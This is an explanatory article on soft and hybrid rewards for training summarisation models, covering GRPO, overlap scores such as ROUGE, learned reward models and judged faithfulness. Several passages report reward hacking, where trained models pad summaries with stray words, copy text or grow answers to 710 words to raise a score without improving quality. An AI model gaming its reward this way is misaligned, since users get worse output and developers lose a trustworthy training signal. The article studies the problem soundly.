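# Soft and hybrid verification: training language models on overlap scores combined with judged faithfulness

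## Rewards, verifiers and why summaries are only partly checkable

Soft and hybrid verification score a language model's outputs during reinforcement learning on tasks where no program can determine whether an answer is right. Summarisation is the usual case. A program can compare the last number in an algebra solution with the known answer, but a news article has no single correct summary, and two good ones may have few words in common. A program can still count the words a summary shares with one written by a person, and a second language model can check the summary for claims the article does not support. Soft verification turns such checks into graded scores, such as 0.6, rather than a pass or fail. Hybrid verification combines different kinds of scores into one number, and training pushes the model towards outputs that raise it.

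For example, a model has to summarise one sentence from a local newspaper: "The city council voted 7 to 2 on Monday to close the Elm Street library in June rather than pay $4 million for repairs." An editor has already written a reference summary for comparison: "council votes to close library over repair costs". The model produces four candidate summaries.

- A: "officials will shut the library rather than pay for repairs"
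- B: "council votes to open library over repair costs"
- C: "council votes to close library"
- D: "the vote was held on Monday"

A is a good summary that shares almost no words with the reference. B copies the reference except for one word, which reverses the decision. C is correct but omits the reason, and D is true but contains almost no information. Most people would rank A first and B last, though it's debatable whether a false headline is worse than an empty one. A useful score has to roughly match that ranking without a person judging each summary.

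### How a score trains a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible output for a prompt. Reinforcement learning adjusts those probabilities. For each prompt, the model samples several outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes the higher-scoring outputs more probable and the others less probable. The designer needs a scoring procedure but not perfect answers, and training does not encourage any quality that the procedure misses.

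Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, decides what counts as "better-scoring" by comparing each output with the others for the same prompt. If a group of G outputs has rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of output i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

that is, the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage raises the output's probability and a negative one lowers it, more strongly the further the advantage lies from zero. The older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needed a second network of about the model's own size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO puts the group average in its place, which saves a good deal of memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 outputs.

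If a model gives four answers to an arithmetic question and only one is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation (dividing by four, not three) is 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. GRPO also limits how far one round of sampling can move the model. In an example from *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, the usual limit is 20 per cent, so raising the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) from 0.01 to more than 0.012 brings no further benefit before the next round.

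A second restraint is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The general objective, as Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, write it, is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where x is the prompt, y the output, π_θ the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy, usually of the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The coefficient β sets the price of drifting away from that copy. GRPO puts this term directly into the training loss and leaves the rewards alone, so it does not disturb the advantages.

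In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps outputs close to the kind of text on which their learned scorer had been reliable. *DAPO* drops the penalty on the ground that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. Dropping it is easier to accept when the reward is an answer match, which works equally well on strange outputs. The case for the penalty looks stronger for summaries, where strange outputs may score too highly.

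### Fixed checks and learned scores

A verifiable reward is a training score from a fixed check, such as an answer match or a unit test. The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. The recipe kept the existing objective, including the KL penalty, but replaced the learned scorer with a verification function. The function returned 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For school mathematics, it extracted the final number and compared it with the known answer. For prompts with formal constraints on the response, a small program tested each type of constraint.

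The learned scorer that this function displaced is a reward model, a model that learns from preferences to give any response a quality score. Stiennon and colleagues showed people pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post, asked which was better, and collected 64,832 such comparisons. They then trained a network to output one number r for each summary, so that the probability of a person preferring summary y₁ to y₀ came out as

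$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big)$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The training data record which summary won and nothing about why. Accuracy, completeness, tone and length all end up in the same number, in proportions that nobody chose.

A reward model is useful because it can score any text, but this is also a weakness because it scores even text unlike anything in its training comparisons. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, describes using rules to score mathematics, code and logic, and reward models to score general requests. The reward model for helpfulness learned from 66,000 pairs ranked by another of the company's models. In the last stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer exposure could lead to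 reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises but what it was meant to measure does not improve.

Fixed checks and learned scores can both be inaccurate. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested several scorers on 750 solutions to mathematics problems, many of which had answers in awkward formats. One rule-based checker accepted only 10.1 per cent of the correct solutions and 0.3 per cent of the wrong ones. A reward model with a lenient threshold accepted 91.7 per cent of the correct solutions and 46.4 per cent of the wrong ones. A better-written rule-based checker accepted 68.4 per cent of the correct solutions and none of the wrong ones, so the first checker's errors were partly due to how it was written. Still, strict rules tend to reject good answers in unfamiliar wording, which makes them a poor fit for summaries, since a good summary nearly always has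 unfamiliar wording.

### When every output gets the same mark

Suppose a developer scores the four library summaries with the kind of check that works for arithmetic, giving 1 for an exact match with the reference and 0 for anything else. All four get 0, even though A and B deserve different scores. The mean and standard deviation are also 0, so the advantage is zero divided by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is undefined and that standard implementations set the advantage to 0. *ExTra* (2026) shows in a lemma that the reward part of the objective then has no gradient, so only the KL penalty, if there is one, still acts on the model.

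The same thing happens when every output passes. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), what matters is the spread of rewards within the group, not how many outputs were wrong. *DAPO* deals with the problem by sampling extra prompts and discarding those whose outputs are all right or all wrong. This suits mathematics, where a model of middling ability gets many problems right some of the time. It doesn't help with exact matching of summaries, because almost every group would be discarded.

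A more sensible pass-or-fail check for the library example would fail any summary that contains a false claim. Now A, C and D get 1 and B gets 0. The advantages are +0.58 for each of the three and −1.73 for B, so the model can learn from them. But training reinforces D exactly as strongly as A, and a model that came to write "the vote was held on Monday" for every council story would not be penalised.

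Graded scores are an obvious remedy because GRPO accepts any single number as a reward, and four different summaries will rarely get identical grades. But GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, so rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. A difference of 0.01, which could easily be noise in the scorer, then moves the model as much as the difference between a right answer and a wrong one. A graded reward therefore nearly always gives the update a direction, but whether that direction is good depends on the quality of the grades.

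### Soft, hybrid and partly verifiable

Soft verification gives a response a graded score instead of a pass or fail. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt with three requirements: the response must be a list of three bullet points, mention Paris, and avoid the word "travel". A response that meets two of them gets 2/3, whereas a strict check would give it 0.

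Hybrid verification combines at least two kinds of check in one reward, such as a computed word overlap and a model's judgement. People often use "soft" and "hybrid" together, but neither implies the other. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that learns, among other things, to locate objects in images. One of its rewards is the area that the predicted and true regions share, divided by the total area they cover. This reward is soft because it can take any value from 0 to 1, but it isn't hybrid because a single deterministic formula produces it. A rule that gives a summary 1 if it has at most ten words and a judge (a language model that scores another model's output) finds no false claim, and 0 otherwise, is hybrid but not soft. *DeepSeek-R1* uses a reward that is both for general requests, adding up a reward model's score, a format check and the proportion of words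 in the right language.

A continuous score can also be unreliable. The reward model in the comparison by Tao and colleagues produced smooth scores and still put many wrong solutions above a lenient threshold. A more telling example comes from *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a language model from the Chinese company StepFun. A judge checked research reports against a list of criteria and marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. The middle grade often did not match expert preferences, so the developers merged the three grades into two, and they report that this gave clearer learning signals and faster convergence. This is one team's experience with one kind of judge, but it is a reason not to assume that more grades provide more information.

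A task is partly verifiable when checks exist for some qualities of a good answer but not for others. Researchers classify tasks by verifiability in different ways. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) separates tasks with a definitive ground truth from those with subjective criteria such as creativity. Tang and colleagues call data unverifiable if no reasonably simple automatic procedure can check the answer. They acknowledge that the boundary is often blurry, and they also use a middle category, "semi-verifiable". *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides tasks into those whose input fixes the answer, those whose answer becomes fixed once some further context is available, and those whose answer is never fixed.

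Summaries do not fit neatly into any one of these categories, because different qualities of the same summary belong in different ones. The bullet-point example from Dash and colleagues is a slightly misleading guide to summaries, because every requirement in it has a clear check and the response fails one of them. Some requirements for a summary have no clear check, even when the summary is excellent.

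### Which qualities of a summary admit a check

Brevity is the easiest property to check, because a program can count words and compare the count with a limit. All four library candidates would pass a limit of ten words. The program can't determine what the limit should be, though. Stiennon and colleagues note that the right length depends on how one trades conciseness against coverage, and they had to correct their results for length because their models had learned to write longer summaries.

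A summary is faithful if its source supports everything it says, whether or not the source is true. If a newspaper article misreports a vote, a summary that repeats the mistake is still faithful. Faithfulness can therefore be checked against the source alone. Comparing words is not enough, though, because replacing "close" with "shut" can preserve the meaning, while replacing it with "open" reverses it. Telling these changes apart requires judging what the text means. In automatic training, another language model usually does this, and it can make mistakes.

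Coverage, the share of the source's important content that a summary contains, is harder to check because somebody first has to decide what is important. A reference summary records one person's decision. The editor who wrote "council votes to close library over repair costs" kept the decision and the reason and dropped the date, the vote count and the $4 million. Compared with that reference, C is missing the reason and D is missing everything. A candidate that said the library would close in June would get no credit for the date, though many readers would want to know it. Comparing a summary with a reference therefore partly measures agreement with whoever wrote the reference.

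Fluency cannot be checked against a document. A judge can say whether a sentence reads well, but the standard depends on the genre. B and C leave out grammatical articles, which is normal in a headline but clumsy in a letter.

Usefulness is the hardest quality to check, because it depends on facts about the reader that appear in neither the source nor the reference. A parent who takes children to the Elm Street library needs to know the month of closure, while a taxpayer may care only about the repair bill. Developers can ask people which summary is better, or train a reward model on their answers, but people don't always agree. In a sample of the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected, the hired labellers agreed with the researchers on the better summary 77 per cent of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time.

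## Overlap with a reference summary as a reward

An overlap score replaces the human labeller with a count of the wording a summary shares with its reference. The same summary always gets the same score, which removes disagreement between labellers. Researchers first used these scores to compare summarisation and translation systems, and later used them as rewards for training those systems.

### ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore

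ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) is the main family of overlap scores for summaries. Every version starts from a number of matches, m, between a candidate summary and the reference. Precision P is the share of the candidate that matches, recall R is the share of the reference that the candidate reproduces, and F1 combines the two:

$$P = \frac{m}{c}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{r}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{c+r}$$

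where c is the length of the candidate and r the length of the reference. Padding lowers precision, omissions lower recall, and F1 is high only when both are high.

The versions differ in what counts as a match. ROUGE-1 counts single words. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, so c and r are then numbers of pairs. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. For example, "library votes to close council over repair costs" contains every word of the editor's reference from the library example, so its ROUGE-1 is 1. The longest common subsequence is six words, "votes to close over repair costs", so its ROUGE-L is 6/8 = 0.75.

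The editor's reference, "council votes to close library over repair costs", has eight words. The four candidates get these ROUGE-L scores, and GRPO would turn them into the advantages in the last column:

| Candidate | Words | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "officials will shut the library rather than pay for repairs" | 10 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.111 | −0.85 |
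| B: "council votes to open library over repair costs" | 8 | 7 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | +1.13 |
| C: "council votes to close library" | 5 | 5 | 1.000 | 0.625 | 0.769 | +0.85 |
| D: "the vote was held on Monday" | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.13 |

B, the false headline, ranks first on ROUGE-L and A, the best one, ranks third, so training would make B more probable and A less probable. B's wrong word lowers its score from 1 to 0.875. A harmless synonym would lower it just as much, since "council votes to shut library over repair costs" also scores 0.875.

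Matching longer sequences helps a little. ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs, gives C 0.727 and B 0.714 because the wrong word in B breaks two pairs. But A now gets 0, as does D.

BLEU, which comes from machine translation, uses precision and handles omissions with a separate penalty. If pₙ is the share of the candidate's n-word runs that also occur in the reference, the usual formula is

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1, e^{1-r/c}\right) \cdot (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}$$

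Every run of words in C occurs in the reference, so C loses points only through the length penalty, e^(1−8/5), and scores 0.55. B has the right length, but its precisions are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 1/5, so it scores 0.50. A has no matching word pair and scores 0, unless the program adds a small correction for zero counts. BLEU therefore ranks the true headline C slightly above B, but partly by luck, because B's wrong word is in the middle, where it breaks many runs. If the wrong word came last instead, B would score 0.84, however badly that word changed the meaning.

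BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A language model turns each word into a vector that depends on its context, and BERTScore pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text. The average similarity over the candidate's words gives precision, and the average over the reference's words gives recall. "Shut" can then get credit for matching "close", but so can "open", because words with opposite meanings occur in similar contexts and tend to have similar vectors.

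### What the score depends on

Many ROUGE programs strip word endings before comparing words, a step called stemming. In the library example, "repairs" then matches "repair", and A's score doubles to 0.222. D's score rises from 0 to 0.143 because "vote" now matches "votes". Two developers who both report ROUGE-L may therefore be using different rewards.

Length also affects the score. If a model copied the whole 24-word newspaper sentence, it would match four of the reference's words in order: "council", "to", "close" and "library". Its recall would be 0.5, four times A's, so a reward that used recall alone would encourage copying. F1 reduces the benefit of copying, but the copied sentence still scores 0.25, more than twice A's score.

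Adding a second reference can raise a paraphrase's score. If another editor writes "city will shut library rather than fund repairs", A shares six words with it in the same order and scores 0.667. If the program keeps each candidate's best score, A moves close to C, but B stays at 0.875 because an extra reference cannot lower a best score. Averaging over the two references gives B 0.500, C 0.462 and A 0.389, which narrows the gap without changing the order. However, most large summarisation datasets have only one reference for each document, as *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) points out.

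That single reference may also be poor. A standard dataset for news summarisation pairs articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* with the highlights the sites published beside them. When Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to rate summaries on a seven-point scale, the highlights averaged 5.54 and the first three sentences of the article averaged 6.23. The three sentences were about 50 per cent longer, but after a correction for length they still scored slightly higher than the highlights, at 5.68. The researchers then examined 20 cases in which labellers had strongly preferred the opening sentences. The highlights left out a key point in 13 of them, often because their writers assumed that the reader had seen the headline, and contained information that was not in the article in 10. Training on overlap with such a reference rewards a model for guessing the unsupported claim and penalises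 it for including the missing key point.

Real outputs for one prompt also tend to have much closer scores than the four library headlines. *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, by Liang, Li and colleagues, shows two responses to a request for 66 words in support of a petition to save a television series. People gave 1 out of 5 to a 688-word response that objected to the request, and 4 to a 58-word response that did what the prompt asked. Their ROUGE-L scores were 0.06 and 0.08, which is the right order, and in a group of two GRPO would turn those scores into advantages of −1 and +1. BERTScore gave the bad response 0.82 and the good one 0.80, so GRPO would push equally hard in the wrong direction.

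### Training summarisers on ROUGE

An alternative to rewarding overlap is to train the model to reproduce the reference word by word, which is called likelihood training. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) gives two reasons not to rely on this alone. First, the model always continues from the reference's words during likelihood training but from its own words in use, so its errors build up. Second, a good summary may order or phrase things differently from the reference, which likelihood training treats as a mistake and ROUGE partly allows.

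Their model, built at Salesforce, trained on 287,113 news articles from the CNN and *Daily Mail* dataset. In the reinforcement stage it wrote two summaries of each article, one by random sampling and one by taking the most probable word at every step. The update made the sampled summary more probable if its ROUGE-L score was higher than the second summary's, and less probable if it was lower. The second summary served as the baseline, as the group average does in GRPO.

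The researchers also trained a version on a weighted sum of the reinforcement loss and the likelihood loss:

$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\text{ML}}$$

They set γ to 0.9984. It looks as though likelihood hardly counted, but the two losses differ greatly in size and γ makes up for that. For the human evaluation, five people rated each summary of 100 test articles from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the important parts. ROUGE is on a scale of 0 to 100 here:

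| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on the reward alone produced the highest ROUGE scores but the lowest human ratings for readability and relevance. Readability fell more, but the drop in relevance is a bigger problem for ROUGE, since overlap with a reference should measure whether a summary captures the important content. The mixed version scored somewhat lower on ROUGE but highest on both human ratings. *Deep Communicating Agents for Abstractive Summarization* (2018) trained on likelihood alone first, then switched to the same kind of weighted sum.

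One test article described how the racing driver Jenson Button missed the start of a Grand Prix. The reward-only summary began well but then broke into fragments such as "To lead 2,000 laps", followed by a stray "In" and "And". It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the likelihood-only summary and 44.00 for the mixed one. The mixed summary was mostly in whole sentences, but one made the garbled and false claim that Button "was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain". The raters scored readability and relevance, with no separate scale for faithfulness, so the result is good evidence that mixing the two objectives makes the prose more readable but weak evidence that it prevents false claims.

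### How a model can raise its overlap without writing better

The formula for F1 offers a likely explanation for the stray words. The model can't see the reference while it writes, so each extra word is a bet. Suppose a summary already has m matches, and one more word has a probability p of adding another. The expected score rises if

$$\frac{m+p}{c+1+r} > \frac{m}{c+r}, \qquad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{m}{c+r} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

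The reward-only model averaged a ROUGE-L of about 0.39. At that level, adding a word raises the expected score if the word has more than about a one in five chance of extending the match. Common words like "in" and "and" may well meet that threshold, and so may the names of people in the article, whether or not they form a sentence. Paulus and colleagues do not give this explanation, but another of their results fits it. When they tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly. ROUGE-2 scores on this dataset were around 0.16, so the threshold was only about 8 per cent, although a new word is also less likely to complete a matching pair than to match on its own. Padding raises the score most easily when scores are low, as they usually are on tasks with many possible answers.

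A model can also raise its score by copying from the source. References generally reuse names and phrases from the article, so a copied phrase is more likely to match than a paraphrase, as the copied newspaper sentence showed. Some copying is harmless, and people often like it, but the reward will favour it even when a paraphrase would be shorter and clearer.

All of these scores penalize errors of meaning only weakly. Swapping two people's roles in a summary leaves ROUGE-1 unchanged, because only the positions of their names change. Stiennon and colleagues report that reordering the sentences also has little effect on ROUGE. By contrast, their larger reward model scored the original above a version with reversed roles about 97 per cent of the time. Training on an overlap reward therefore does little to discourage such errors, though it doesn't particularly encourage them either.

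### ROUGE compared with learned rewards

ROUGE remained popular for a long time because it ranks systems fairly well. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* accepts that ROUGE correlates with human judgement at the level of whole systems, where errors on single summaries can average out over many documents. But reinforcement learning needs a score that can separate better from worse summaries of the same document. On 2,500 summaries with human ratings, ROUGE could hardly identify the ones people liked. The researchers then trained a scorer on human ratings, using only the document and the summary as input, with no reference. It correlated significantly better with human judgement, and summarisers trained with it received higher human ratings than the best systems of the time.

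Stiennon and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward more directly. They sampled up to 2,048 summaries from a supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters and kept the one with the highest ROUGE or the highest reward-model score. This is not reinforcement learning, since the model's parameters stay the same, but it shows which summaries each score selects under strong optimisation. As the number of samples grew, quality peaked sooner under ROUGE than under any of the reward models, and at a substantially lower level. But when the team trained hard against an early reward model, its scores eventually became anti-correlated with human preferences.

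They also measured how often each score agreed with a labeller about which of two summaries from the same model was better. On pairs from the supervised model, ROUGE agreed with the labellers 57.7 per cent of the time. A measure of how much of the post each summary copied did as well, at 58.0 per cent, and the larger reward model reached 70.8 per cent. On pairs from a model trained on human feedback, ROUGE's agreement fell to 49.9 per cent, no better than chance, and the reward model's fell to 62.3 per cent.

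The reward model had an advantage in this test because it had learned from choices by the same labellers. But it also did well on news articles, agreeing with labellers 66.5 per cent of the time without any training on news. ROUGE most likely got worse because the labellers usually preferred the improved model's summaries to the references. When a model writes better summaries than the references, similarity to a reference is no longer a sign of quality.

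### PrefBERT, a small learned replacement

A learned scorer can be small and can still use a reference. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, a later version of the study with the petition example, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer called PrefBERT with 150 million parameters. It takes a reference answer followed by a generated answer as input. They trained it on 19,000 such pairs with quality ratings s from 1 to 5, which they rescaled to the range 0 to 1 as (s − 1)/4. PrefBERT learned to predict the rescaled rating by minimising the squared error, and its prediction was then used as the reward in GRPO. It doesn't receive the prompt, so it can detect a missed instruction only through the contrast with the reference.

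The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on questions and writing instructions, using groups of four outputs. They compared PrefBERT with ROUGE-L, BERTScore and a reward model with 3 billion parameters that needed no reference. GPT-4 scored all the test outputs from 1 to 5, and four of the paper's authors rated outputs for 150 prompts on the same scale without knowing which model had written them. The results for the 3-billion-parameter model were:

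| Reward | GPT-4's mean | Human mean | Rated 4 or 5 by humans | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 37.8% | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 41.7% | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 41.5% | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 51.0% | 258 |
| 3-billion-parameter reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 31.7% | 710 |

GPT-4 rated the ROUGE-trained model below its starting point, while the human raters put it slightly above. GPT-4's mean rating of the smaller model fell much further after training on ROUGE-L, from 3.21 to 2.62. The 3-billion-parameter model also became more repetitive after ROUGE training, with the share of its word pairs occurring more than once rising from 4.69 to 8.59 per cent.

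PrefBERT got the highest human ratings, but the size of its lead is unclear. Its overall mean rating, 3.36, is lower than its means on the three component datasets (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5), so at least one of these figures must be wrong. It beat ROUGE-L on every dataset, though by only 0.05 on the overall means. Because the raters were the authors and there were only 150 prompts, this is encouraging but limited evidence for a small learned scorer.

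The ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 during training, and Li and colleagues suggest that the signal was too weak for the model to learn much. But in GRPO, small differences in reward don't mean small updates. It seems more likely that the differences had little to do with quality and the updates largely cancelled out. The tasks may also have been unusually ill-suited to ROUGE, because reference answers averaged 185 words and a good answer could take many forms. A one-line summary of a short article leaves less room for variation.

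### The case for counting words anyway

The simplest argument for overlap is that it takes little compute. ROUGE needs no model, runs in a moment on an ordinary processor, and gives a score that anyone can check by hand. GRPO requires a score for every output in every group, so even a modest reward model adds a lot of computation over a training run. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, training the 3-billion-parameter model on the large reward model took 10 hours longer than training on the other rewards, mostly because the outputs became so long.

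The long outputs suggest a better argument, that a reference ties the model to a text somebody has approved. The large reward model tended to reward length, and training on it produced answers of 710 words that GPT-4 rated highly and people didn't. Models trained on ROUGE-L stayed close to their original length. Overlap with a reference can also be exploited, as the Grand Prix summary shows, but it's difficult to score well with text unrelated to the subject. The reference can even be more useful as a reward than as a text to imitate. Likelihood training on the same references gave the lowest human rating in the study, 1.93, which the researchers blame partly on casual or mistaken answers in the data.

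The same tie to the reference is also the main objection, because it holds back a model that could write something better and passes on whatever the reference's writer left out or made up. Overlap seems easiest to defend for tasks with good references and fairly fixed wording, and hardest to defend for long answers or models that already write better than their references. Some later methods, such as BLEUBERI and RLVRR, still build rewards from matches with references, and several recent summarisers use ROUGE as one reward among others.

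Candidate B is false because it contradicts the newspaper article. The formula for ROUGE doesn't include the article, so better references would not solve this problem. More references would still help candidate A, and a more careful editor would help any summary that includes what the first editor forgot.

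## Faithfulness scored by a model

A faithfulness score compares the summary with the newspaper article rather than with a reference, so it can penalise B for its false claim. Counting words isn't enough for this, so a trained model has to compare what the two texts mean. The model's mistakes then become part of the reward.

### What faithfulness leaves out

A summary is faithful if the source article supports what it says, even if the article is wrong. If an article misreports a count that was really 6 to 3, a summary that gives the correct count is unfaithful. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, describe a summary that called a man named Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador. The researchers accept the description as correct, but the article never mentioned his job. *FaithBench* (2024), a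 benchmark of summaries by ten language models, has a separate label, "benign", for unsupported claims that agree with general knowledge.

Coverage and relevance are also separate measures. Relevance is how much of the summary is worth including. C is relevant but omits the reason for the closure. A copy of the whole newspaper sentence has full coverage, though many readers would find parts of it irrelevant. D does badly on both because its six words give only the day of the vote and leave out the library and the decision. D is nearly useless but still perfectly faithful, since the vote was on Monday according to the article, and an empty summary would be faithful too.

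### Ways to compare a summary with its source

An entailment classifier is the simplest tool. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must accept the second, and researchers have published large datasets of text pairs labelled for this relation. A model trained on them takes the article and the summary and outputs the probability that the article entails the summary. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) lists the usual labels as entailment, contradiction and neutral. B contradicts the article. "Council votes to close library after protests" would be neutral, because the article neither confirms nor rules out protests, and would also fail. The classifier needs only one pass over the two texts, so scoring every output in a training run takes fairly little compute.

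A general language model can act as the judge instead, given the article, the summary and an instruction. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, asked their judges for an explanation and the exact words of the first unsupported passage, or "none" if there was none. A summary failed if the judge quoted any passage. For B, the passage would be "open", and a person could check that verdict in seconds.

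A judge can also split the summary into claims and check each one. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting unsupported content, or hallucinations, uses the formula

$$\text{Faith}(y) = \frac{\text{number of supported claims in } y}{\text{number of claims in } y}$$

On the library example, the whole-summary verdict and the claim fraction differ only for B:

| Candidate | Claims | Whole-summary verdict | Claim fraction |
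|---|---|---|---|
| A | officials will shut the library; they will not pay for repairs | 1 | 2/2 = 1 |
| B | the council voted on the library; it voted to open it | 0 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| C | the council voted to close the library | 1 | 1/1 = 1 |
| D | the vote was on Monday | 1 | 1/1 = 1 |

B's score of 0.5 depends on how the judge splits the headline, which also mentions repair costs and so could yield a third claim. If that claim is "repair costs influenced the vote", the article supports it and B gets 2/3. If it is "the library will open because of repair costs", B gets 1/3. *HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025) keeps claims close to whole clauses to avoid splitting too finely. B is a single clause, so it would probably get 0 under this method. The system also replaces pronouns with names so that each claim makes sense alone, and it passes a summary only if the source supports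 every claim that can be checked.

Question-answering methods use one model to write questions about the summary and another to answer each question twice, once from the summary and once from the article. The score is the share of answers that agree. For B, "Who voted?" gets "the council" from both texts, but "What will happen to the library?" gets "it will open" from one and "it will close" from the other, so the score is again 0.5. Questions written from the article would measure coverage instead; for example, C contains no answer to "Why is the library closing?" Malin and colleagues point out that a vague question or a wrong answer can distort the score, and that the extra models need a lot of computation. But the method does show which answer is wrong. Roit and colleagues note that training could then penalise the wrong words directly, whereas an entailment score applies to the whole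 summary.

### One false claim among several

If faithfulness is the only reward, B's partial credit makes no difference to GRPO in the library example. Scores of 1, 0.5, 1 and 1 give the same advantages as 1, 0, 1 and 1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Partial credit matters only when the group also contains a worse summary. Suppose the model writes a fifth headline, "mayor opens new hospital", which scores 0 by either method. With whole-summary verdicts, B and the hospital headline both get −1.22. With claim fractions, B gets −0.50 and the hospital headline gets −1.75, which seems fairer.

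But a claim fraction also rewards padding. Adding to B that the vote was held on Monday raises the fraction from 1/2 to 2/3, and adding the vote count raises it to 3/4, though the headline is still false on its main point. A strict rule, under which one unsupported claim fails the whole summary, prevents this but encourages brevity. If each claim independently has a 95 per cent chance of being supported, a summary with three claims passes 86 per cent of the time and one with ten claims passes 60 per cent of the time.

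Benchmarks usually define faithfulness by the strict rule, but their annotators don't always apply it. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five open-weight language models judge every sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks. They compared the human label for each summary with the lowest sentence score, which corresponds to the strict rule, and with the average. With all five judges, the average correlated better with the human labels on two of the benchmarks, and with three of the five it also did on the other two. With the largest judge, the correlations on one benchmark were 0.47 for the average and 0.39 for the lowest score.

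A single wrong verdict from a judge can change the lowest score completely, so judge error might explain the difference. To test this, the researchers checked 492 sentences by hand and concluded that the judges were accurate enough to rule it out. They also reviewed summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five judges had flagged a sentence. Of the 78 flagged sentences they checked, 61 were unfaithful. A developer who picks the judge that agrees best with human labels may therefore choose a lenient one.

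### Turning a verdict into a graded score

The easiest way to get more than a yes or no is to ask the judge for a grade from 1 to 5 and rescale it to the range from 0 to 1. StepFun's trouble with the middle grade of a three-point scale suggests that the extra grades may not mean much. Alternatively, a developer can ask the same yes-or-no question several times, with some randomness in the judge's output, and use the share of positive answers, so that eight out of ten give 0.8. Ten answers take ten times as much compute as one, and the score is still noisy. If the judge answers yes 80 per cent of the time, a score based on ten answers has a standard error of about 0.13.

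The judge's own probabilities provide the same information from a single call. Before a language model outputs a token, it assigns a probability to every possible token. If p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities of the two verdicts, the score is

$$r = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})}$$

If the judge assigns a probability of 0.72 to "yes", 0.18 to "no" and 0.10 to everything else, the score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.8. The share of "yes" among sampled yes-or-no answers would approach the same number as the sample grew.

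A token probability measures the judge's confidence, while a claim fraction measures how much of the summary is supported. B should get a token probability near 0 because it's clearly false, even though half its claims are supported. A might get 0.9 because the judge is slightly unsure whether "officials" is an acceptable word for the council. If every summary in a group is faithful, the rewards differ only through small differences in confidence like this one, and GRPO turns these into full-sized advantages.

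### Token probabilities as rewards for exam answers

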